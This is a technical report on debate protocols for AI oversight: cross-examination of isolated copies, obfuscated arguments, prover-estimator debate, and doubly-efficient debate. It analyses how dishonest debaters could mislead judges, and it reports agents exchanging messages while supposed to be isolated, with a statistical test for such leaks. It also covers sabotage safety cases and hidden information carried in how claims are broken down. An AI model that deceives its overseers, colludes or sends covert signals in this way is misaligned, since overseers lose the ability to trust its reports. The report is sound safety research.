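Repeated questioning can also hurt an honest debater. If her copies give a clumsy or mistaken answer one time in twenty, a dishonest opponent has a 40% chance of getting at least one such answer in ten attempts, and he can show the judge that answer without the others. A commenter on the 2019 work asked about a related danger, in which an honest debater uses the same symbol for 4 in one place and 2 in another, and so appears to contradict herself. The commenter thought the surrounding context would probably clear this up, but context would help less with a real mistake. Showing the judge how often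 each answer came up would be fairer, but would take more of the judge's attention.

Contradictions matter so much because judges in the 2019 format are told to assume that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and to make only true claims. A judge who finds convincing evidence that one side has lied or misled should therefore decide against that side, without weighing the two cases as a whole. If both sides agree on a claim, the judge may take it as true.

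This could be a problem in training, where both debaters may be partly dishonest, especially early on. Barnes and colleagues worried that judges would then reward complete honesty but not small steps towards it, which would make honesty hard to learn. A commenter replied that the debater who lies more will, on average, be caught first, which already rewards lying less. But the commenter added that much depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points, because a debater who is caught will then argue that the point never mattered.

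Cross-examination has uses besides dealing with ambiguity. A debater can ask early questions to find out which claims both sides accept, then build on those. She can also make an evasive opponent take a position. Suppose she asks whether a claim $C$ is true, and her opponent's copy answers that the question is badly framed. If her opponent later relies on $C$, she can show the judge that answer. The researchers hoped this would leave evasive debaters with nothing specific enough to argue from, but they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still beat the rules.

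### A copy keeps its notes

A copy knows more than the transcript. It is a copy of the whole debater, so it also has whatever notes, plans and unspoken thoughts the debater had at that moment. Let $h_t$ be what the judge had seen at time $t$, $n_t$ the debater's private information at that time, and $q$ the question. The copy's answer has the form

$$a = g(h_t, n_t, q).$$

This formula excludes everything that happened after $t$ and the questions put to other copies. It includes $n_t$, which the strict version of the information constraint would forbid, so cross-examination binds a debater to her own past self as well as to the transcript.

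The notes are necessary here because Bob wants to know what Alice meant by "between", and the transcript doesn't make that clear. Two copies of an honest debater with only the transcript would have to guess, and they might guess differently and look like liars. With notes, an honest debater decides once what her words mean, and every copy gives the same answer.

Dishonest debaters can prepare notes too. One commenter compared this to a game in which one player thinks of a word and the other asks questions to find it. A cheat can switch to a new word whenever the guesser gets close, as long as the new word fits all the earlier answers. If a copy of the cheat has to name the word from the cheat's notes, the cheat must write one down beforehand and can't switch later. Yes-or-no questions are easier to cheat on. If the copy is asked whether the notes contain a word, it can say yes even when they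 don't, because the notes may include an instruction to pretend.

### Three ways to get a copy

Nobody can copy a person, so the team looked for games people could play that would create the same incentives. It also named a version for machine-learning systems but gave no details.

In principle, a language model is easy to copy. A developer saves everything the model had read and written up to a certain point, including any reasoning hidden from the judge, and starts a new run of the same model from there. Leaving out the hidden reasoning would produce a copy without notes. A commenter suggested using one network for both debaters, so that they share internal states as well as weights. As with the access to activations proposed in 2018, this would backfire if a copy of Alice could read the states that Bob's side produced later.

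The version for two people relies on good faith. If Alice's answer to a question about an earlier claim isn't the one Bob expected, they go back to the round in which she made the claim. Alice confirms how she will answer the question, and they replay the debate from there, with Bob free to make different moves. In the primes example, Bob attacks the second count, expecting Alice to say that 5 belongs only to the first range. When she says that it belongs to both, they go back, she confirms this reading, and Bob attacks the double counting instead.

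This game works by putting Alice's answer on record before Bob chooses again. Alice is never isolated, and she remembers what Bob attacked the first time. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, Bob has correctly predicted every answer he wanted to use, which has the same effect as Alice having committed to those answers. Each surprise leads to a replay, and each replay can contain new surprises, so a debate between stubborn players could take exponentially long. A losing player could also keep claiming to be surprised so that the debate never ends. The players therefore have to cooperate on the procedure and tell each other enough about their arguments to make surprises rare, even though they disagree about the question.

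The third version uses real isolation and needs two teams of two, Alice with Anna and Bob with Ben. Anna and Ben leave the room, and Alice and Bob start to debate. They can write as many notes as they like about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. When Alice answers a question about an earlier part of the debate, Bob can challenge her answer if he suspects she has fitted it to what happened since. Anna then comes back, reads the debate and the notes only up to the text that the question is about, and answers the same question. Ben reads the whole debate and both answers, without being told who gave which. If he correctly picks out Anna's answer, Bob's team wins the debate.

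Anna plays the copy. If Alice's answer follows from her notes, Anna should give much the same answer, and Ben can only guess which one is Alice's. If Alice has shifted her meaning to escape an attack, Anna will often answer differently, and Ben, who knows about the attack, can tell which answer was meant to escape it. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this game and expected it to need more work. Commenters soon found several problems with it.

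### Objections to the team game

The most serious objection concerns a team that is losing. If both answers are equally good, Ben picks the right one half the time. Let $w$ be the probability that Bob's team would win if the debate simply went on. If a wrong guess means losing, a challenge wins with probability $1/2$, so the team should make one whenever $w$ is below $1/2$. If a wrong guess costs nothing and the debate continues, the challenge is worth even more:

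$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 w.$$

A dishonest team with a 10% chance of winning can raise that chance to 50% under the first rule and 55% under the second, against opponents who have done nothing wrong, which defeats completeness. A second commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that a groundless challenge should have only a tiny chance of success.

The first commenter also noticed that a challenge passes information to a partner. Ben reads the whole debate, including Bob's notes, while Anna sees only the early part. Bob might therefore call a challenge just to bring Ben up to date, for instance when he is in a position with two conflicting answers and needs Ben to choose the same one. Cancelling the challenge whenever the two answers are identical would remove the coin toss but not this leak. If each debate were limited to one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest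 team from using it.

The second commenter proposed a fix. Bob asks a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Alice answers it, and Anna answers it from Alice's notes up to that round. If their answers differ, Bob wins outright. The debate no longer needs Ben, so nothing leaks to him, and a groundless challenge normally fails because honest partners give the same answer.

They may not agree on every question, though, as the same commenter admitted. Bob can ask something so obscure, and so far from the subject of the debate, that the notes don't help. If Alice and Anna each say yes with probability $p$, independently of each other, their answers differ with probability

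$$2p(1-p),$$

which reaches one half when $p = 1/2$. A question that leaves both women guessing brings back the coin toss that the repair was meant to remove. Easier questions cause trouble as well if Bob can ask many of them. With a 2% chance of disagreement each time, ten questions give him an 18% chance of winning against an honest team.

A reply pointed out a different weakness, that Alice and Anna can agree in advance to say yes to everything, so their answers never differ. The reply suggested reversing the question at random for one of them. If Alice says yes when asked whether the animal is a dog, and Anna says yes when asked whether it is not a dog, they have contradicted each other. But this fails if the women can tell which version is reversed, and it restricts Bob to questions that are easy to reverse. The person who proposed the repair answered that Bob also uses these questions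 to advance his argument and can therefore phrase them so that a yes helps him, but agreed that there was something odd about the rule.

Yes-or-no questions also lose some of the original game's power. When Alice says "dog" and Anna says "canine", a person such as Ben can see that the difference is unimportant. He can also notice a suspicious shift in a long answer that yes-or-no questions would not have revealed.

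### Prediction, and leaks between copies

Another commenter pointed out that Anna doesn't have to see what happened after she left the room if she can predict it. Suppose Bob usually attacks the first count. Alice sees the attack and says that 5 belongs to the first range, and Anna, expecting the attack, says the same. Their answers match, although both women chose the reading to suit Bob's move.

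The commenter proposed removing the rewinding. Bob instead asks Alice directly as soon as he suspects that she is exploiting an ambiguity, and if her answer undermines his line of attack, he starts another. This takes longer but is safer, because Bob chooses his target after hearing the answer, and in the primes example every reading leaves him something false to attack. Questioning a copy before committing to a target helps in the same way, because Alice then gains nothing by having predicted Bob's usual target.

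Isolation can also fail because copies exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had done this when they were supposed to be isolated from one another, so a developer who relies on separate copies has to check that they can't communicate.

The definition of a copy suggests one such check. Let $s$ be something that happens later in the debate, such as which count Bob attacks. If the copy is isolated and a coin toss decides $s$, then for every answer $a$

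$$P(a \mid s) = P(a).$$

The developer can take one saved copy of Alice, run the rest of the debate many times with Bob's target chosen at random, and ask the copy the same question after each attack. If the copies place 5 in the first range much more often when Bob has attacked the first count, information about his target is reaching them. With 200 runs for each target, the probability of a gap of more than ten percentage points by chance alone is less than about 5%. To test for messages between copies, the developer can vary the question it asks a second copy and check whether the first copy's answers change.

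The coin toss is essential because, if Bob always chose his target by habit, the developer could not tell a leak from a good prediction. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because copies might use a channel only rarely, or only in debates unlike the ones the developer ran.

Cross-examination makes a dishonest debater stick to one version of his argument, but the honest debater still has to find the error in it. In some of the team's 2019 physics debates, the honest debater was sure there was an error but couldn't say where.

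## Proofs for debaters who cannot find the flaw

Cross-examination did not fix every problem in the physics debates. A dishonest debater could still win without hiding anything, by making what Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows which of its many steps contain the few errors. Questioning an isolated copy of the debater who made the argument doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know either.

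### How to build an obfuscated argument

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been using. They drew some of these arguments as trees, in which each claim rested on those below it. The questions were about a floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the error except to check every claim, and at the early branches nobody could tell which half of the tree contained it.

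Alice has to defend an answer, so she looks for a related claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that this claim is true and that it supports her answer, then defends both statements in the same way. After enough repetitions, she is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can derive almost anything from them.

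Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Alice has to defend a false statement $F$. She picks a statement $P$ that, as far as anyone knows, is as likely to be true as false, and she claims

$$P \quad\text{and}\quad P \Rightarrow F.$$

If $P$ is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since a false premise implies anything. If $P$ is true, the second claim is false. Exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can only guess which. Alice can then split each claim again. To support $P$, she picks another uncertain statement $Q$ and claims $Q \Rightarrow P$ and $(Q \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P$. If $P$ is true, both of these are true, and if it is false, exactly one of them is. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false. Bob can honestly say only that any particular statement is true with probability 1,023/1,024.

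The judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano expanded less than half of two honest argument trees and already had about 30 claims in each. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed most over a claim that one put at about 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater there, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Even 99% confidence in each claim isn't enough for a long chain, because thirty independent claims that each hold with probability 99% will all hold only 74% of the time.

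In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, an author who vouches for it and an opponent who insists that it contains an error but can't say where. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step is also correct if it is obfuscated.

A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument is of this kind. Someone replied that an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, which makes it hard to defend step by step to a layperson. Another commenter suggested that both sides write out their full arguments first, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can reliably establish answers only to problems in the class MA, whose yes answers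 have a short written proof that a fast randomized checker can verify. The earlier proofs, which gave the debaters unlimited computing power, covered far more, reaching PSPACE or NEXP.

### A number with no factors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number $x$ that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that $x$ is not prime, but the test doesn't find the factors, and nobody knows a fast method that does. RSA encryption depends on this. Alice nevertheless claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into $q$ intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor.

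At least one of her $q$ claims is false. In the older protocols, Bob has to choose which claim to dispute, and Alice then divides that interval again. Bob can't reliably choose a false claim each time, because doing so would soon lead him to a factor of $x$, which he can't compute. If he guesses, and only one interval in each round contains a factor, he chooses the right interval in all $d$ rounds with probability $1/q^d$. With ten intervals and six rounds, that is one in a million.

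Barnes and Christiano had used a similar example, but did not expect factoring itself to defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that her proof of the primality test is much easier to check than Alice's list of intervals. Her opponent's failure to find an error in the proof would then be evidence that it is correct. Honest debaters had no similar way to persuade the judge about the physics arguments.

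### Estimating instead of finding

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, Bob no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and bet on whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she has no basis for choosing which probability to bet on or in which direction.

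The protocol took its present form in a July 2026 revision. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun joined the paper as authors after they found and corrected an error in the main theorem.

Before the first round, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability $\hat p_d$ that the right answer is yes. A random source that neither controls draws a yes or a no with Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer. The debate then runs through rounds numbered from $k=d$ down to $k=0$. In each round before the last:

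1. Alice bets that Bob's current probability $\hat p_k$ for the claim under discussion is too low ($b=1$), too high ($b=-1$) or about right ($b=0$).
2. She breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint distribution over the subclaims, meaning a probability for every possible pattern of true and false.
4. The random source draws a pattern $z$ from that distribution. A fixed rule $M$ turns the pattern into a verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. The rule might be that all the subclaims have to hold.
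5. Alice receives $r^k\, b\,(M(z)-\hat p_k)$ and Bob loses the same amount.
6. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round, and Bob's probability for it becomes $\hat p_{k-1}$.

Because $r$ is below 1, the stakes rise as $k$ falls. With $r=1/4$ and $d=3$, the opening reward is 1/256, and the stakes in the following rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1.

In the last round, the claim is about a few places in a proof that nobody has written out in full. Alice again bets on Bob's probability. A fresh run of Alice, given only the question and the place, then writes what the proof contains there. The judge decides whether that part is correct, and the judge's answer replaces $M(z)$ in the payoff.

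Each step may use only part of what the debate will eventually contain:

| Step | What it may depend on | What is still open or withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's opening probability | The question | Alice's later subclaims |
| Alice's bet | The current claim and Bob's probability for it | Bob's estimates for the subclaims |
| Bob's estimates | The question and the subclaims | The random draw, and which subclaim Alice will pursue |
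| Alice's choice of subclaim | Bob's estimates | The next round |
| Alice's final answer | The question and one place in the proof | The rest of the debate |

The order of these moves protects both debaters. Suppose Bob gave a claim probability 0.80, and his estimates for the subclaims will imply 0.83 or 0.77, equally often. If Alice bets before seeing those estimates, she earns nothing on average. If she could bet afterward, she would pick the right side every time and earn 0.03 times the stakes. Bob, in turn, has to give his estimates before he knows where Alice will look. If he knew, he could be accurate there and put his errors elsewhere, just as Alice, in the prime-counting example, could falsify the half of the range that Bob's coin had not selected.

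The fresh run in the last round resembles a cross-examined copy, except that it has no notes. As with the copies in the graph-colouring example, its possible answers together form a single fixed proof, so Bob has a fact to estimate. If several proofs are valid, separate runs of an honest prover must choose the same one, and the theorem assumes that they can.

### Ten subclaims, one of them false

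Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must hold. Both debaters know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the main claim probability 0. He gives each subclaim a 1/10 chance of being the false one, so each has a 0.9 probability of being true.

Bob has to give a joint distribution because Alice could exploit separate probabilities for the ten subclaims. If the random source treated the subclaims as independent, all ten would come out true with probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$. Alice could then bet that Bob's 0 for the main claim was too low and earn 0.35 times the stakes on average. In the 2025 version Bob gave conditional probabilities, which contain the same information as the joint distribution. He would say 9/10 for the first subclaim, 8/9 for the second if the first holds, and so on down to 0 for the tenth if the other nine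 hold.

Alice now picks a subclaim and bets that its 0.9 is too low. If the judge settles it in the next round, at stakes of 1, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

$$0.9\times 0.1 \;-\; 0.1\times 0.9 \;=\; 0.$$

Betting that 0.9 is too high gives the same two terms with their signs swapped, so it also earns nothing. She could also split the subclaim into ten again. Bob would then assign probability 0.9 to the flaw being somewhere else and 0.01 to each of the ten new places. He would give each new subclaim 0.99, so his error on the true ones would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01.

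Bob's numbers only have to be indistinguishable from the truth to Alice, and they are not correct in any strong sense, because each subclaim is either true or false. Specifically, if Alice is shown the subclaims, Bob's distribution and a pattern of answers, any test she can run must give nearly the same average result whether the pattern is the true one or a random draw from Bob's distribution. Obfuscation makes this easy for Bob, because whatever hides the flaw from him also hides it from Alice.

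### What the theorem guarantees

An honest Alice faces a different danger. Bob may deny a true claim while giving each of her subclaims a probability only slightly below 1. If those small errors are enough to sink the main claim, his estimates fit together and she earns almost nothing from any single bet. The theorem therefore needs stability. Let $z$ be the true answers to the subclaims, and let $z'$ be random answers, each of which is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, however the errors are correlated,

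$$P\big[M(z')\neq M(z)\big]\;\le\;\rho\,\epsilon .$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies find effective. Suppose eight of twelve studies are favourable. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. The expected number of errors among the eight is at most $8\epsilon$, so two or more are wrong with probability at most $8\epsilon/2 = 4\epsilon$, and $\rho$ is 4. A chain of twelve steps that must all hold is less stable. If the errors never coincide, it fails with probability $12\epsilon$, so its $\rho$ is 12.

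The completeness half of the theorem guarantees that an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on average against any estimator, however powerful. This requires that the prover know the right answers to the subclaims that can come up and that her argument be $\rho$-stable. If each condition holds for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the guarantee covers all but a fraction $2\gamma$.

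With $r=1/\rho$ the guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let $e_k$ be the error in Bob's probability in round $k$. Alice always bets in the right direction and then pursues the subclaim about which Bob is most wrong. Stability limits how far his new estimates can pull the verdict away from the truth, so in each round before the last she expects at least

$$r^k\,(e_k-\rho\, e_{k-1}) \;=\; r^k e_k - r^{k-1}e_{k-1}.$$

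In the last round she earns $e_0$. When we add up the rounds, everything cancels except $r^d e_d$. The opening reward contributes $r^{d+1}(1-e_d)$, because the random draw matches her true answer with probability $1-e_d$. For $\rho\ge 1$ the total is

$$r^{d+1}(1-e_d)+r^d e_d\;\ge\; r^{d+1}\;=\;\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}} .$$

Bob can delay being caught by spreading his lie thinly over the subclaims. But he can't shrink the lie by more than a factor of $\rho$ per round without becoming inconsistent, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

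The soundness half says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average earnings to

$$\frac{P[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small margin chosen in advance. A prover who is right about 60% of the questions gets at most 60% of the honest payoff, plus the margin. This holds whether or not her arguments are stable. It has a practical use too, because a developer can see from the prover's average payoff whether training has worked.

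Bob's strategy needs a circuit whose size is of the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question and each gate may call a function available to Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as effort comparable to hers, which is true only for a small, fixed number of subclaims. The factor $q\,2^{3q}$ is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. The margin also has to be well below the honest payoff. With $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ that payoff is 1/256, and a margin of a tenth of it contributes another factor of about 6.6 million.

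The proof shows that a sufficiently small Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find him. Its procedure starts with an estimator that treats every pattern as equally likely, looks for a test by which Alice could tell the estimates from the truth, corrects them and repeats. Each correction uses the right answers, which nobody has, so the procedure can't be run, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say. Training would have to find Bob another way.

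A second theorem concerns the outcome of training. It considers an equilibrium in which Alice chooses her strategy first, knowing that Bob will choose his best reply. If nearly all questions meet the two conditions for completeness, Alice answers more than a fraction $1-5\epsilon$ of them correctly, where $\epsilon$ is now an error rate fixed in advance. This guarantee is an average over questions and does not cover any single debate. Protocols with worst-case guarantees work differently. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, the prover commits to all its answers before a verifier checks a few random positions.

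### A prover who knows where the flaw is

The calculation with ten subclaims depended on Alice's ignorance. Suppose she knows which subclaim is false and Bob doesn't. Bob gives it a probability of 0.9, like the others, and Alice gains 0.9 by betting that this is too high. If a debate with $\rho=4$ and $d=3$ ends this way, her gain is 230 times the payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest prover. Alice gets this gain by exposing the flaw in her own argument, so the protocol rewards her for planting a flaw that only she can find.

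In the exchange described in the opening section, Irving addressed this case by requiring that Bob be a model similar to Alice, with access to her thoughts or context. He conceded in the same thread, under his post with Brown-Cohen, that the paper had never stated this assumption, because researchers had taken it for granted for years. If Alice is a very different or stronger model, the reply no longer works, and she may be able to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

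The theorem expresses the assumption as a shared set of functions, so Bob's circuit may call anything that Alice could use, including her own strategy. Suppose her strategy bets against the seventh subclaim whenever Bob estimates 0.9 for all ten. Before he answers, Bob can run her strategy on those estimates, see that it attacks the seventh, and lower his estimate for that subclaim. Bob can find out what Alice knows this way as long as her strategy contains that knowledge.

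But suppose Alice made $x$ herself by multiplying two primes, and kept a note of them. The theorem defines her strategy as taking only the question and the messages as inputs, so the strategy can't use the note. Bob can run that strategy as often as he likes without learning the factors. The theorem therefore relies on the looser version of the information constraint from the beginning of the report, especially for the prover, who must not have private information that the estimator can't access.

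Real models have such information in their hidden reasoning and intermediate results. A commenter on the debates between people had proposed using a single network for both debaters. That would give Bob roughly what the theorem assumes he has, but only if Alice couldn't read his states in return and predict his next estimates.

### True arguments that lose

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but doubted that it should change anyone's mind about obfuscated arguments. In her comments under the forum post, she wrote that she had always seen them as a problem of completeness. A protocol can be sound if it rejects every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had been looking for a way to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that look the same, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation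 with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The revision keeps the title, although the abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

The guaranteed payoffs support her point. The honest physics arguments were fairly conjunctive, meaning that an error in any one of many claims could invalidate the whole argument. For three rounds with twelve claims in each, all of which must hold, the guaranteed payoff is $1/12^4$, or about 1 in 21,000, compared with 1 in 256 for the drug studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after about $\rho^d$ debates, while random guessing in the older protocol takes about $q^d$. These numbers are equal for purely conjunctive arguments, in which all $q$ subclaims must hold, because then $\rho = q$.

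They accept that their protocol will sometimes reject a true answer that both debaters know, because the prover can support it only with an unstable argument. They think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since instability does not help a prover defend a false answer. They add that a prover needs only one stable argument and that training will steer her towards it. They also argue that anyone who relies on imprecise human judgments should be suspicious of arguments that need those judgments to be very precise.

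The last of these points is convincing for questions that rest on a mass of evidence, as in empirical science or law, but much less so for mathematics, where one wrong step invalidates a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. The physics puzzles don't fit neatly into either category, because they are reasoned step by step but in ordinary language that no proof checker can read. The safety claim is also limited, because on a question with no stable argument, an honest prover may get as little reward as a dishonest one, and training then gives it no incentive to be honest.

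Nobody knows how many real questions have stable arguments. According to a partial answer in the 2025 version, a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim. The construction replaces a single piece of evidence with a majority vote among several. If eleven pieces are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

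*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post, describes what happens if the evidence only appears to be independent. Suppose all eleven pieces rely on the same source, which is wrong 10% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking single pieces reveals nothing unusual, but the majority is now wrong 10% of the time as well. Brown-Cohen and Irving had raised as an open question whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

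The revision drops the result about independent evidence, and its definition of stability allows for any correlation between errors. Under that definition, if all eleven pieces are correct, their majority vote has a $\rho$ of 11/6, because at least six of them must be wrong to overturn it. With any number of pieces, $\rho$ can't fall below 1, since they might all fail together. Redundancy therefore helps less than it did in the first version, but nobody has to show that the pieces are independent any more. Nobody has yet checked whether debaters can find arguments with a low $\rho$ on questions that matter.

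One commenter proposed starting to measure this with debates about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, where the debaters see the proof and the judge does not. A dishonest debater can present a different valid proof, if one exists, and the honest debater then has to appeal to what makes a proof natural. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence that a proof is natural.

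### From the theorem to a trained system

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe what they call the first end-to-end test of the protocol, in which they used reinforcement learning to train language models on long-context reasoning tasks with verifiable answers. They encountered misaligned incentives, even though they had designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about an equilibrium that training may never reach.

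Biased judges are a separate difficulty. A commenter on the forum post imagined people who find any negatively worded claim improbable. Suppose such a judge gives "the bridge will hold" 90% and "no part of the bridge will fail" 40%. Alice can present one as a subclaim of the other. She then wins either way, because Bob's estimates are inconsistent if he predicts the judge's reaction to both claims, and he disagrees with the judge at the end if he keeps them consistent. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He noted that a systematic bias might already lead people to the wrong result even if they could judge every branch of the argument tree, and that a protocol can at best be robust to some kinds of bias.

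The May 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving shows how much else a developer would need. It outlines an argument that an AI system doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research. The argument rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after deployment, and that its work can tolerate occasional errors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) likewise says that such cases link success in debate to honesty only under further assumptions about training and deployment.

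Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer their protocol as a contribution to the theory behind this case. It supports the step from skill at debate to honesty if the arguments are stable and the estimator can access what the prover knows. The guarantee holds only on average, and a prover who answers 99% of questions correctly could still choose the remaining 1% to do damage, so the case also needs the claim about tolerating errors.

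Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list an unsolved problem with the subclaims. A prover can often break down a claim in many equally good ways, and her choice among them can carry information unrelated to the question. The payoffs depend on whether Bob's probabilities are accurate, so they give her no reason to avoid sending such information.

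## Proofs that rest on committing before a random check

In the prime-counting example, Bob's coin exposed a false count half the time, provided Alice hadn't seen the coin. The same kind of check works on longer lists. Suppose Alice answers 100 questions, ten of them falsely, and Bob then draws one for the judge to check. He catches her one time in ten. Let $B$ be the set of questions she answered falsely, and let Bob draw question $i$ with probability $p_i$. As long as her answers can't depend on the question $I$ that he draws, he catches her with probability

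$$P(I\in B)=\sum_{i\in B}p_i .$$

If Alice learns $I$ before she answers, the probability can fall to zero, as it did when she saw the coin. She therefore has to commit to her answers before learning $I$, but Bob can read them all before he decides how to draw it. Commitment also helps when Bob picks his target deliberately, as in the simplest of these protocols.

### Writing out the whole computation

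Brown-Cohen and colleagues released doubly-efficient debate as a preprint in November 2023 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. It is called doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than is needed to solve the problem, and the judge does far less. The task is a list of instructions that takes $T$ steps to carry out, and some steps require human judgment. Alice claims that the result is yes, and Bob disputes it.

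1. Alice writes out every step of the computation.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, together with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks that one step, asking a person if the step calls for human judgment.

Suppose the instructions are to add up 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5. The correct running totals are 3, 4, 8, 9 and 14. Alice claims that the sum is 15 and writes 3, 4, 8, 10, 15. Bob points to the fourth total, and the judge sees that 8 plus 1 isn't 10. If Alice had known that Bob would dispute the fourth total, she could have written 9 there and jumped to 15 at the fifth.

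Here Bob reruns the computation to find the step where Alice went wrong. He doesn't pick a step at random, because if only one of a million steps were wrong, he would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. He can always rerun the computation in about the time Alice needed. Obfuscated arguments don't arise, because Alice has to write everything out.

This version uses cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues define more broadly than the researchers who ran the debates between people. Their definition lets everyone question isolated copies of the debaters and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. They suggest making a copy by removing the earlier messages from the model's context, which also removes any notes in those messages. Without cross-examination, the judge reads every message, so Alice gives only midpoints, as in the PSPACE protocol. The judge then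 has to read about 20 complete memory states for a computation of a million steps.

After training, the protocol needs no human judgments at all. The developer trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects to a step.

In another version, Alice writes the instructions herself as a plan, justifies the plan, and then carries it out. Bob may dispute any step of the justification or of the work. The guarantee covers only plans that people could have checked themselves by reading a long but manageable argument.

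### When raters disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. A second protocol therefore treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, and Alice claims that the instructions lead to yes with probability at least 2/3. The debaters produce the computation one bit at a time:

1. Alice states the probability $\hat p$ that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
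2. An isolated copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1.
3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. The bit is 1 if the result is at most $\hat p$, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may object that $\hat p$ was wrong. The debate then stops, and the judge compares $\hat p$ with the answers of many people.

If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

The numbers 0.7 and 0.6, for example, give 0.3. If one of the two numbers is truly random and the other can't depend on it, the result is random too, so an honest debater doesn't need an honest opponent to get a fair draw. But suppose $\hat p$ is 0.5 and Alice's copy can see that Bob's copy chose 0.6. Alice's copy can then answer 0.7 to make the bit 1, or 0.2 to make it 0. Alice would control every bit without stating a false probability that Bob could object to.

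Whether Alice states $\hat p$ before or after seeing that round's random result matters less than it seems to. If she saw the result first, she could adjust $\hat p$ to fall on the side she wanted, but only by as much as Bob would accept, and she can shift the odds by the same amount without seeing the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn and asks that it leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and states that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

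Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of a final yes changes by less than $K\delta$. $K$ is small when the result is the average of many people's answers, but large when it is whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing a single answer reverses that result.

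Up to constant factors, the three protocols cost the following, where $S$ is the memory the computation uses and $l$ is the length of a question put to a person:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads every message | $T\log T$ | $S\log T$ | Constant |
| Cross-examination | $T\log T$ | $l\log T$ | Constant |
| Cross-examination, raters disagree | $K^2\,T\log T$ | $K^2+l\log T$ | $K^2$ |

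In the last protocol, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. If the debaters repeat the debate 101 times and the judge picks whoever wins the most rounds, that probability rises to about 98%.

The published protocol needs only a constant number of human answers, but that number is still too large to be practical. The protocol sets $d=\lceil 150K\rceil$ and has the judge collect $192\,d^2\ln 100$ answers after an objection. For $K=1$ that is about 20 million answers, because the judge has to tell whether Alice's probability is off by as little as 1/600. The theorem is about how the number grows, and a more careful analysis could probably reduce it.

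### Truth values first, then the draw

Writing everything out takes a lot of work, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in their paper on prover-estimator debate. A debater who writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and answer every plausible criticism in advance. If an argument splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the debaters have to work through all 970,299 claims at the bottom, even though the judge has to check only one.

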